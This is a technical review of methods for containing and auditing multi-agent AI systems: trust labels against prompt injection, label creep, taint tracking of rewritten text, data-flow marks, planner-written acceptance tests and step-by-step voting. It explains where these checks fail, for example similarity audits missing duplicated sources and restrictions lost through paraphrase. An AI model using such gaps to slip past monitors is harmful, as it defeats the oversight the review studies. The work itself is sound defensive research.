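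Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and that these mistakes can do as much harm as an attack. In one of their test runs, for example, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction in the account. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines because they were untrusted. The planner didn't open them, decided that one transaction was suspicious because the amount was high, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success. FIDES allowed the change because the planner hadn't read the subject lines. Reading them would have made the planner's context untrusted, and FIDES would have blocked the change.

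Trust labels can reduce how often an agent needs human approval, but Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can replace approval only as a defence against attacks, because they don't protect against hallucinations or misunderstandings. Somebody who approves a payment might also notice that the amount is wrong. If the agent no longer needs to ask, nobody has that chance to correct it, although a tired approver might have missed the error anyway.

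Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a conclusion from what supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. Trust labels track influence and the claim records that travel with evidence track support, so neither can replace the other.

Labels can prevent agents from inventing data, which is one kind of honest mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' system, agents act by writing programs in Haskell, a language that assigns a type to every value and checks that a program follows the type rules before running it. In one test, agents compiled bibliographies on 100 topics in computer science. The function that adds an entry to the file accepted only values of the type "Trusted Bib", and an agent could get such a value only by fetching the entry from DBLP, an established database of publications. None of the 925 citations had a wrong author,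 year or identifier. An ordinary agent with a web search tool made at least one of these errors in 19 of its 1,002 citations.

This worked because the model couldn't give the trusted label to its own writing. The fund could similarly have code copy the two revenue figures from the annual reports and calculate the growth rate, so the model couldn't turn 380 into 308. The model could still choose the wrong line of the accounts, just as the bibliography agent could choose an irrelevant paper, and the value would still be labeled trusted.

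### Label creep

Joining labels can make data less trusted but never more. Over a long task, almost everything may therefore end up untrusted, a problem known as label creep. If one document in twenty is untrusted and an agent reads fifty of them, the chance that its context becomes untrusted is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%,

assuming each document is untrusted independently of the others. Once nearly every output has the same label, the label no longer helps anyone decide what to allow. Agents that do research on the web are especially exposed, since reading untrusted pages is their job. In Girrens and Wang's main experiment, about 53% of runs with labels ended because the check rejected the plan.

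The problem can also last beyond a single task, because SPA stores results with their labels. An invoice that an agent retrieves on Monday still restricts what it can do on Tuesday. If the isolated model summarises an untrusted email, the summary is also untrusted, so summarising the email can't make its content more trusted.

This rule prevents laundering, but it makes no allowance for later checks. Suppose a reviewer agent compares the news article with the ferry company's official timetable and confirms every route. The article now has better support, but any report that draws on it is still labeled untrusted. Girrens and Wang suggest allowing a limited endorsement after an explicit check, which would let new evidence raise a label for a particular purpose.

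Another way to address label creep is to use finer labels. FIDES already labels separate fields of an email, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. But a language model processes its whole context together, so fine distinctions in the input are hard to preserve in the output. Costa and colleagues describe earlier research on identifying which messages influenced a response and regenerating it from those alone, so that the new response can have a more permissive label. In the ferry example, this could recover the growth rate by leaving out the article.

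Graded labels would give an estimate of how much each source affected the output, instead of marking it only as trusted or untrusted. One method that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes is to remove or alter a source and measure how the agent's actions change. This is still a research problem. A developer would also have to decide how much untrusted influence to allow, and even a small influence can change one important digit.

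Authenticating sources could also reduce the number of untrusted inputs. A signature from a known maintainer might justify treating software documentation less strictly than an anonymous web page. But a signature shows only where the document came from, so the paper recommends against trusting signed data automatically.

Zhou and colleagues use quarantined subagents to keep untrusted data away from the main agent. The main agent starts a subagent that has a separate label. When the subagent reads a web page, its label falls, but the main agent's label stays the same. The subagent returns its result as a sealed value, which the main agent can pass to a suitable tool without opening it.

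FIDES and CaMeL also isolate the model that reads untrusted text, but they give it no tools. Zhou and colleagues' subagents can use tools, and the system checks each call against the subagent's current label. A subagent that has read a web page can therefore search for something else, as long as the search doesn't require trusted input. This flexibility probably helped ELBA complete more tasks than CaMeL, but ELBA also took about three times as long, mainly because its agents call the model again as new data arrives.

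Subagents help most when the main agent can forward a result without reading it. An analyst agent that has to reason about a research agent's findings must read them, and its own work then becomes untrusted too.

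## Tracing influence after text has been rewritten

Joined labels mark everything an agent writes after it reads an untrusted page, whether or not it used the page. If the page later turns out to be wrong, the operator needs to know which outputs it affected. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that tries to identify those outputs from the log of a finished run.

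### Three ways a source can spread

Taint tracking began in ordinary software. A tracker marks data from an untrusted source, then marks anything the program copies or calculates from it. This works because every instruction specifies which memory locations it reads and writes. A language model has no such instructions linking parts of its prompt to parts of its output. A tracker can mark the entire output, as label joining does, or search it for the source's words, which fails when the model paraphrases.

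Suppose a news article wrongly reports that a ferry company will open a route to an island in April, and an investment fund's agent reads it. Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flow:

- **Explicit content propagation:** the content survives, perhaps in other words. The agent's report mentions "a spring extension of the network".
- **Implicit control influence:** the source changes what the agent does but leaves no text behind. The agent books a call with the company's finance director, which it wouldn't have done without the article, and the invitation doesn't mention the route.
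- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the agent saves a note about the route in its memory, and a later session uses it.

Reuse from memory also falls under one of the other two categories, because the later session may repeat the note or only act on it.

### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

The developer first lists the sources (tools that may return untrusted content) and the sinks (tools whose actions have consequences, such as sending an email). NeuroTaint records each tool call in a provenance graph, whose links carry marks from sources to later steps. When the agent saves content to memory, NeuroTaint saves the marks with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the content, even days later. The graph then shows which sources could have influenced each sink.

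Four tests look for surviving content, starting with the strictest:

1. NeuroTaint adds a random identifier to whatever a source returns and checks whether the identifier reaches the sink.
2. It finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts. A match needs at least 15% of the length of the shorter text.
3. It converts both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures their similarity. A match usually needs a score of at least 0.60, or 0.85 for content retrieved from memory.
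4. It splits a long source into short passages and compares each one, so that a single relevant sentence isn't lost in a long page.

If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's content with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a judge model predict whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint reports an influence. For the ferry company, the judge model would be given the log without the article and predict whether the agent would still have booked the call.

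This is only a prediction, because under the published prompt the judge gives an opinion without rerunning the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that even a very detailed log can't show that one step depended on another, and they recommend funding the ability to replay runs before funding more detailed logs.

*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses replay to trace honest mistakes. One agent checks the claims in a finished run against scientific literature and the web, and another replaces a false claim with a correct one. The system then regenerates the rest of the run to see whether the final answer becomes correct. This can separate the mistake that caused a wrong answer from mistakes that made no difference.

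### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, the source is supposed to influence the sink, and in the other half both appear but the source has no influence. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline derived from FIDES, which blocks actions according to trust labels.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

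F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The difference is large, but the baseline is weak. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, better than the baseline's 0.522. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. It also missed 23 of the 40 cases of influence without text. Label joining should normally catch these, because once the agent reads the source, its context stays untrusted. The baseline therefore seems to check for known paths between tools and leave out much of what the real FIDES does.

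Cai and colleagues also built the benchmark around the flows that NeuroTaint targets, because they knew of no existing benchmark that labelled those flows. NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows. Both had an F1 of 0.760 on ToolEmu, and on the basic version of InjecAgent, NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and the baseline 0.993.

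Of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms, 14 came from scenarios in which the output shared a topic with the source without drawing on it. It wrongly flagged every such scenario. That is a serious weakness for research pipelines, where almost every source shares a topic with the report. The safe scenarios also used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of 0.60, which would reduce false alarms. Someone auditing real runs couldn't set the threshold this way, because they wouldn't know in advance which runs were safe.

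NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 influences without text and 28 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents. It found 35 of the 42 flows in which several steps had reworded the content. The seven it missed were more than half of its 13 misses overall, so long chains are probably harder to audit than short ones.

The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 0.547. This stronger model sometimes declined to act on the untrusted content, and the benchmark counted a miss even though there was no flow to find. The lower recall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that NeuroTaint got worse at finding flows.

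The audit takes little time and compute, averaging 0.25 seconds per unit of the run and about 457 tokens per question to the judge.

### When removing a source changes nothing

The counterfactual test can fail when several sources contain the same claim. If five news sites carry the story about the ferry route, the agent will still book the call after any one of them is removed. NeuroTaint removes sources one at a time, so it could miss the influence of all five.

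Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that if an output depends only on whether at least one copy of some content remains, removing one of several copies has no effect. When they added two more copies of a value to each prompt in tests on four open models, the AUROC of a test that removes one copy fell from 0.93–0.97 to 0.54–0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. An auditor could remove all the copies at once, but would first need a record showing that they belong together.

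The result can also depend on what replaces the original content. If a city's buses need a range of 350 kilometres, changing a reported range from 400 to 380 doesn't affect the decision, but changing it to 260 reverses the decision. Xu and colleagues found 84 cases in which one replacement value left a model's output unchanged but another did not. A test that removed the value detected 46% of them.

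Xu and colleagues built a tool called Sightline that examines attention, the internal weights that control how much a model draws on each part of its input. It learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention mean that the output used an input. When they set it to miss about 1% of the inputs that an output had used, it ruled out 44–66% of those that the output hadn't used. In an agent with trust labels, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, which would slow label creep.

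Sightline takes 0.12–0.20 seconds per model call, while a language model that judges influence by reading the text takes about 13 seconds per input. Sightline needs access to a model's internals, but if the model is closed, an open model can process the same input and output in its place.

### How a mark disappears in a summary

NeuroTaint has to search for reworded content because the text itself no longer shows where it came from. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, define this loss formally. They study companies in which each department has its own agent, and their marks record restrictions on how others may use a piece of information. Let *T*(*t*) be the set of marks on a text *t*, and let φ be a rewriting by a language model. The rewriting loses marks when

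*T*(φ(*t*)) ⊂ *T*(*t*),

which means that the new text has some of the original's marks, or none, but not all of them. Wu and Gong call this "semantic laundering" when the meaning survives. The word refers here to a lost restriction, although a claim that loses the mark "unconfirmed" will also look better supported than it is.

In one example, an engineering agent reports that it has fixed a critical authentication bug in the secret Project Titan. A second agent describes this as an authentication issue in the "flagship project", and a third writes "Improved login security". Software that detects restricted text by searching for "Titan" would flag the first version but not the last. A marketing agent could then put the news in an email to customers, although no agent intended to reveal anything.

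Wu and Gong attach marks to the origin of the information instead of its wording. Each message carries a signed token that identifies the original record and its restrictions. A text based on two sources gets the marks of both, *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂. They prove that rewording cannot remove a mark under this rule. The proof assumes that the software identifies every source correctly and copies the marks at every handoff, which is the difficult part in practice. As with joined labels, a text can keep a mark after it no longer depends on the source.

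They tested their system on 200 scenarios, 160 of which broke a company rule. It had an F1 of 0.95, which fell to 0.53 without the tokens, but blocking everything would have scored 0.89. The published precision and recall imply that the system wrongly blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate actions.

### Carrying marks while the agents work

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses marks to stop harmful actions before they happen. Suppose one agent reads a company's salary records, another turns them into a chart and a third emails the chart to a supplier. Each step could be reasonable alone, and the problem is clear only when someone connects them.

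SafeFlow first labels the user's request with possible risks, such as reading sensitive data or sending something outside the company. Code then copies the labels through every delegation, message, rewrite and summary. Agents can carry out low-risk or reversible steps immediately. SafeFlow holds irreversible steps, such as sending an email, until it has used fixed rules to check the whole path that led to them. Language models help to identify the risks and assemble the evidence, but a model's explanation can't remove a label.

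SafeFlow reduced the success rate across 440 harmful tasks from 69.3% to 12.7%. When only three of the seven kinds of label could pass from one agent to another, 22.8% of the harmful tasks succeeded. With SafeFlow, the average completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 95.0% to 90.6%. It also added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful task.

SafeFlow depends on a complete record of how the steps connect. If the link between reading the salaries and making the chart is missing, the two events appear unrelated and the rules may allow the email. NeuroTaint's similarity test might still connect them, but only after the agent had sent the email.

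*AgentSentry* (2026) applies the counterfactual test during the agent's run. After a tool returns new content, and before the agent's next action, the system reruns the agent from a saved state under controlled conditions to judge whether the pending action follows from the user's task or from the new content. This could stop the first harmful use, but the agent has to wait for the test.

SafeFlow's default rules wouldn't catch an honest mistake, because its labels describe risks such as external sending, not doubts about whether a claim is true. Developers can add labels and rules before a run, so they could mark second-hand claims as unconfirmed and hold a report until someone checks those claims. Dai and colleagues didn't test this use.

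### Finding what to recall

An audit becomes useful to a downstream agent once somebody discovers a source was wrong. Suppose the fund learns in June that the ferry route doesn't exist. It could use NeuroTaint's graph to trace the article's influence to the report, the call and the saved note, and then to anything later sessions based on the note. The fund could then correct the report, delete the note and warn the agents and people who had relied on either. A claim record allows a similar search, but only for inputs that somebody recorded. The audit can also find influences that no agent declared, including the decision to book the call.

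By then the fund may already have bought shares because of the report. NeuroTaint doesn't interrupt the run, so it can't prevent the first use of a bad source, only later ones. This lowers *L*, the loss averted by catching an error. But it also lowers *H*, the harm of a false alarm, because someone rereads a correct output instead of the pipeline losing it.

An audit can therefore be worthwhile at a precision too low for a gate. Half of TaintBench's scenarios are real flows, but real flows may be much rarer in practice. If one in twenty scenarios were a real flow and NeuroTaint's error rates stayed the same, about 38% of its flags would be correct. Gong and colleagues' break-even figures for deleting messages ranged from 66% to 94%, so at 38%, a gate that deleted whatever NeuroTaint flagged would do more harm than good on their tasks. That precision may still be good enough for a list of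 reports to reread.

The list's reliability depends on the log used to produce it. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions of the logging systems they reviewed didn't mention protection against later changes, so an auditor has to trust whoever keeps the log. The audit also begins with a source that somebody already suspects. NeuroTaint can connect the report to the article, but it takes a separate fact-check to discover that the ferry route doesn't exist.

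## A planner that writes the tests before the work begins

NeuroTaint audits a run after it finishes, but developers can also prepare checks before the work starts. A contract for a new machine often includes acceptance tests that the machine must pass before the buyer takes it. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. In its system, VeriMAP, a planner splits a task into subtasks and writes tests for each one before any other agent begins.

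### How systems of several agents fail

Records of failures are part of the case for such tests. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, and applied it to records of more than 1,600 runs. Problems with verification made up 23.5% of the failures they recorded. A check approved wrong work in 9.1% of all failures, the check was missing or incomplete in 8.2%, and the agents stopped before the task was done in 6.2%. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's input. The remaining 44.2% came from the system's design and included cases where agents disobeyed the task's specification.

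A better final check would therefore directly address fewer than a quarter of these failures. Tests written in advance could help with some of the others, because each agent could read them to see what the next one needs from it.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents running on three newer models. Approving wrong work was the failure mode whose frequency differed most between failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some of this gap is expected, because when a run ends with a wrong answer, an agent has usually approved something wrong along the way. The 50% figure also shows that many GPT-OSS-120B runs recovered from a bad check.

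### From a task to a graph of tested subtasks

VeriMAP's planner represents a task as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a subtask, and an arrow from one node to another means the second needs the first one's output. The arrows never form a loop, so the agents always have an order in which they can do the work. Each node contains an instruction, the names of its inputs and outputs, and its tests. If one agent produces a field called "sections", the next agent's instructions use the same name, which should prevent the kind of mismatch that kept *AppSci-Bench*'s contract-review program from reading the contract.

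The agents that carry out the subtasks, called executors, don't see the user's original request, so VeriMAP relies on the planner to put whatever matters from the request into the instructions and tests. Bu and colleagues found that hiding the original problem from later stages can hurt performance.

Some tests are short Python programs that check an output's format or recalculate a result. Others are written criteria, which a language model applies using tools such as search. The planner wrote mostly code tests for programming and mathematics, and mostly written criteria for questions about news articles. It averaged 14 code tests per hard programming task.

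The system then works through the graph:

1. An executor does a subtask, and a verifier runs all its tests. A single failed test fails the subtask.
2. After a failure, the executor tries again with its previous output and the error message or the judge's explanation. It gets three attempts by default.
3. If the third attempt fails, the planner receives the failed plan and a record of what went wrong. It writes a new plan with new tests, and the work restarts from the beginning.
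4. After five failed plans, the system reports failure.

One of the test problems shows how this can work. It asks which value of *x* can never solve the equation

(1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0,

whatever the value of *a*. The executor rearranged the equation to isolate *a*, saw that this meant dividing by zero when *x* is 2 or −2, and gave both as answers. A general-purpose verifier accepted the reasoning. VeriMAP's planner had written a test that puts each candidate back into the original equation. With *x* = 2 the equation becomes 16 = 0, which is never true, but with *x* = −2 it becomes 0 = 0, which is always true. The test rejected −2, and the executor corrected its answer on the next attempt.

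### Acceptance tests for a loan agreement

Suppose a bank wants a summary of the repayment terms in a 40-page loan agreement. The planner assigns one agent to extract the agreement's sections and another to summarise the relevant ones. For the first agent, it writes three tests in code and one criterion in words. The table shows how these checks would treat two mistakes.

| Test | Type | Agent shortens section 7 | Agent leaves out an amendment |
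|---|---|---|---|
| The output is a list, and every item has a title and text | Code | Pass | Pass |
| The titles match the contents page, in order | Code | Pass | Pass |
| Each section's text appears word for word in the agreement | Code | Fail | Pass |
| Each text deals with the subject in its title | Written | Pass | Pass |

In the first case, the agent condenses section 7, on early repayment, and drops a fee. The model that applies the written criterion accepts the shortened text, but the text doesn't match the agreement. The error message names section 7, and the agent copies that section in full on its second attempt.

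In the second case, the last page of the file is an amendment that raises the interest rate from 5% to 7%. The contents page doesn't list it because the parties signed it a year later. The planner assumed that the contents page was complete, so none of its tests checks for unlisted pages. The output passes all four, and the next agent reports a rate of 5%. VeriMAP wouldn't retry or replan, because it does so only after a failed test.

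A test that checks whether every page of the file belongs to a section would have caught the omission, but a planner would write that test only if it had thought of unlisted pages. The same planner also writes the instructions, so the tests are likely to miss an assumption that misleads the executor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a weak planner may write both poor plans and poor tests.

### What each part of VeriMAP contributes

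Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o mini for the executors and the judge. They compared VeriMAP to each model working alone with the same tools, a planner without checks, and a planner whose general verifier judged each output against its instruction. The planner never saw the benchmarks' own tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | News questions (MultiHopRAG) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Hard programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Olympiad mathematics |
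|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Planner, no checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| General verifier, one pass | 73.2 | 86.5 | 28.4 | 82.0 | 23.6 |
| General verifier, full | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP, one pass | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |
| VeriMAP, full | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

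VeriMAP scores highest on all five benchmarks, but some of its leads over GPT-4.1 alone are tiny. It solves three more of the 74 hard programming tasks and two more of the 500 Olympiad problems. Its clearest gain over GPT-4.1 is on the news questions, where the general verifier did almost as well as VeriMAP.

According to the paper's appendix, a failed test changed nothing in the one-pass versions, because the system passed the output on without repeating any work. The rise on school arithmetic from 57.2% to 82.0% therefore can't come from catching errors. It probably comes from the structured, named messages, which Xu and colleagues had switched off in the version without checks.

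In a single pass, without retries or new plans, VeriMAP beat the general verifier by 2–8 points, so writing tests may lead the planner to write better plans, as Xu and colleagues also suggest. Retrying and replanning after failed tests then added 3–9 points to VeriMAP's score and 0–5 to the general verifier's.

Results with other planners were more mixed. With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4, it answered 64.6% of the news questions, compared with 84.4% for Claude alone. A strong model can evidently score lower when it delegates work it could do better itself, even if it tests what comes back.

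Xu and colleagues estimated the additional cost at about a tenth of a cent per task. VeriMAP averaged 1.17 plans for school arithmetic and about 1.85 for the hard programs and Olympiad problems. Its planner cost more than the other systems' planners because it also wrote tests, but its verifier cost less on programming tasks because running code is cheaper than asking a model.

### How much a pass is worth

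Xu and colleagues also counted how often the tests gave the wrong verdict. The figures below are percentages of all tasks.

| | News questions | Short programs | Hard programs | School arithmetic | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 21.8 | 6.1 | 59.5 | 6.4 | 58.8 |
| Wrong, but passed the tests | 21.2 | 2.1 | 23.0 | 6.4 | 55.4 |
| Right, but failed the tests | 4.8 | 18.6 | 21.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

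On the Olympiad problems, about 94% of the wrong final answers had passed every test. An answer that passed was right only about 42% of the time, hardly more often than any other answer. The tests did help earlier in the run, when the executors corrected some of the errors that the tests caught. But "passed all tests" at the end of such a run is not strong evidence that the answer is right.

On the hard programs, VeriMAP's tests also rejected correct solutions. VeriMAP solved 30 of the 74 tasks by the benchmark's count, but its tests rejected 16 of those 30 solutions, so it would have reported them to a user as failures.

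In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, *H* is the harm of rejecting correct work. *H* is smaller when rejected work can be retried than when it is deleted, because the executor can submit the same answer again with more explanation, which mainly uses up another attempt. This no longer holds once the attempts run out. A user who would throw away rejected work should want stronger evidence from a test than one who would read it anyway.

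### What "17.2 times" measures

VeriMAP puts one planner in charge of the other agents' work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this kind of central control with other arrangements. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same, and tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 180 configurations on four benchmarks. A revised version, which also appeared as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks.

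In the independent arrangement, several agents work without communicating and a final step combines their outputs. In the centralized one, a coordinator assigns the work and reviews the results before combining them. The study found that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4.

The original paper defines error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's failure rate. The published numbers can't be that ratio, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and an amplification of 17.2 would mean the team failed 918% of the time.

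| | Single agent | Independent | Central coordinator | Debate among agents | Coordinator plus debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Failures relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Published error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Extra turns | 0% | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |

The second row, calculated from the success rates, shows that independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent. The revised paper calls the larger numbers "trace-level" amplification and says they come from analyzing the text of the runs. They measure errors in the agents' working records, and most of those errors evidently didn't determine whether the task succeeded. In the paper's statistical model, trace-level amplification doesn't significantly predict success once other features of the arrangement are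 included.

Kim and colleagues do have evidence that coordinators find errors. Systems with a coordinator failed to use information established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Systems with some form of review made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent.

Whether a coordinator improves the result depends on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and the market separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Each crafting step changes what is available for the next, so dividing the work uses up the budget on messages without letting agents work in parallel.

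### When the coordinator is wrong

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the coordinator as a filter that catches each worker's error with probability *d*. If *n* workers err independently, each with probability *p*, and one uncaught error ruins the result, then by Lusser's law the result fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

This leaves out the coordinator's own mistakes. If it ruins the result with probability *q*, by misunderstanding the task or combining good work badly, the chance of failure becomes

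1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

If three workers each err 10% of the time and have no coordinator, they fail 27.1% of the time as a group. Reading the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 as a detection rate would give a *d* of about 74%. A coordinator with that detection rate and no errors of its own would reduce failures to 7.6%. But if it ruined one result in five, failures would rise to 26.1%, erasing nearly all the benefit.

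Kim and colleagues tested teams of mixed ability on web research. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. A coordinator apparently doesn't have to be the most capable agent, at least when the workers can find the answers themselves. Kim and colleagues didn't plant errors in their coordinators, so they can't say how large *q* is.

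A mistaken instruction is harder to recover from than a weak review because it reaches every worker, like the shared-input errors in Yu and colleagues' experiments. In the loan example, the bank would get the wrong interest rate even if every worker did its job perfectly.

So someone other than the coordinator has to review the plan. VeriMAP makes this fairly easy because the tests exist before the work starts and a person can read them in a few minutes. A loan officer who saw that the list of sections came from the contents page might ask about amendments.

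## Voting on every step, and the mistakes that copies share

VeriMAP's planner can test only for mistakes it has predicted. Giving several agents the same task and comparing their answers can catch mistakes nobody predicted, because a mistake shows up as a disagreement unless most of the agents make the same one.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used such comparisons to get more than a million consecutive steps right. By Lusser's law, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error and practically no chance of completing a million.

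### How MAKER works

The MAKER system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start in a stack on the first of three pegs and must end up on the third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

MAKER gives each move to its own small group of agents:

1. An agent receives the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replies with its move and the new position.
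2. Ordinary code discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and MAKER asks again.
3. Other agents do the same step without seeing one another's replies. MAKER accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other, then passes the new position to the next step.

All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and *k* was 3. The model had been wrong on 0.22% of steps in an earlier sample, so a chain with one agent per step would typically have gone wrong within the first thousand moves. With voting, the agents got every move right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projected a cost of about $3,500 for a 95% chance of success. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer mistakes per step but would have cost about $9,400.

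Checking the format of replies helped catch errors here, although a message's format usually reveals little about its meaning. About one in ten replies longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with around one in a thousand shorter ones, because a confused agent tended to repeat the same arguments. Discarding badly formatted replies, instead of repairing them, also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

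### Why a lead of three or four votes is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, since scattered errors can't build up a lead. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *r* wrong votes, it contains *r* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

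*p*ʳ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʳ.

Changing every right vote to a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ʳ⁺ᵏ. Whatever *r* is, the original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of them must win eventually, so

P(right answer wins) = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

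Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole puzzle.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step, *p* = 0.99 | Whole puzzle right, *p* = 0.99 | Whole puzzle right, *p* = 0.9978 (MAKER's sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | over 99.9% |

At *p* = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely, so a task ten times as long needs only a slightly larger lead. With a required lead of *k*, each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, which is just over three for MAKER.

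The calculation fails on any step where *p* is below one half. If *p* is 0.4, requiring a lead of three lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to 23%, and a larger lead lowers it further. An average error rate can hide such steps. A rate of 0.22% could mean that the model has a small chance of failing on every step, or that it always fails on 0.22% of the steps. In the second case, MAKER would have got about 2,300 moves wrong however many votes it collected.

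Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors recur on the same steps by running the same 10,000 steps twice. About 22 errors were expected in each run, and no step was wrong both times, which rules out the extreme case where the same steps always fail. A weaker tendency to fail on the same steps did appear in the full run, where more steps started with two wrong votes than independent errors would produce.

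One step needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some agents read one of the lists backwards. They thought disk 14 was on top of a peg when the top disk was disk 2, so they moved disk 13 there. Luckily, they disagreed about where disk 13 should go in the list. MAKER compares the whole reply, including the new position, so it counted these as two different answers and split the votes for the wrong move between them.

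### What the puzzle supplied

MAKER's agents had advantages that agents in an ordinary pipeline lack. Somebody had already divided the task into small steps and written a procedure that works for every step. The next agent needed only the position of the disks and the previous move, so the handoffs lost nothing. Each step had exactly one right reply, and code could compare replies character by character.

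Two good summaries of a winter trial of electric buses will rarely match word for word, so voting on them requires a way to decide whether they agree. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model, which would reintroduce a checker that makes mistakes. They also tried a more general version of their method, in which agents proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem and other agents voted on the proposals. It solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, but answers to multiplication problems are easy to compare.

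Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company whose lab built MAKER, says that no single-agent model can achieve this result. But a single agent allowed to write code could solve the puzzle with a short program, as the paper acknowledges. MAKER is therefore better evidence about voting than about how best to solve such puzzles. It shows that repeated votes can remove nearly all of a model's random errors when the steps are small and clear.

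### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Engineers had hoped for a similar benefit from writing the same program several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification, and the system accepts the majority's output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

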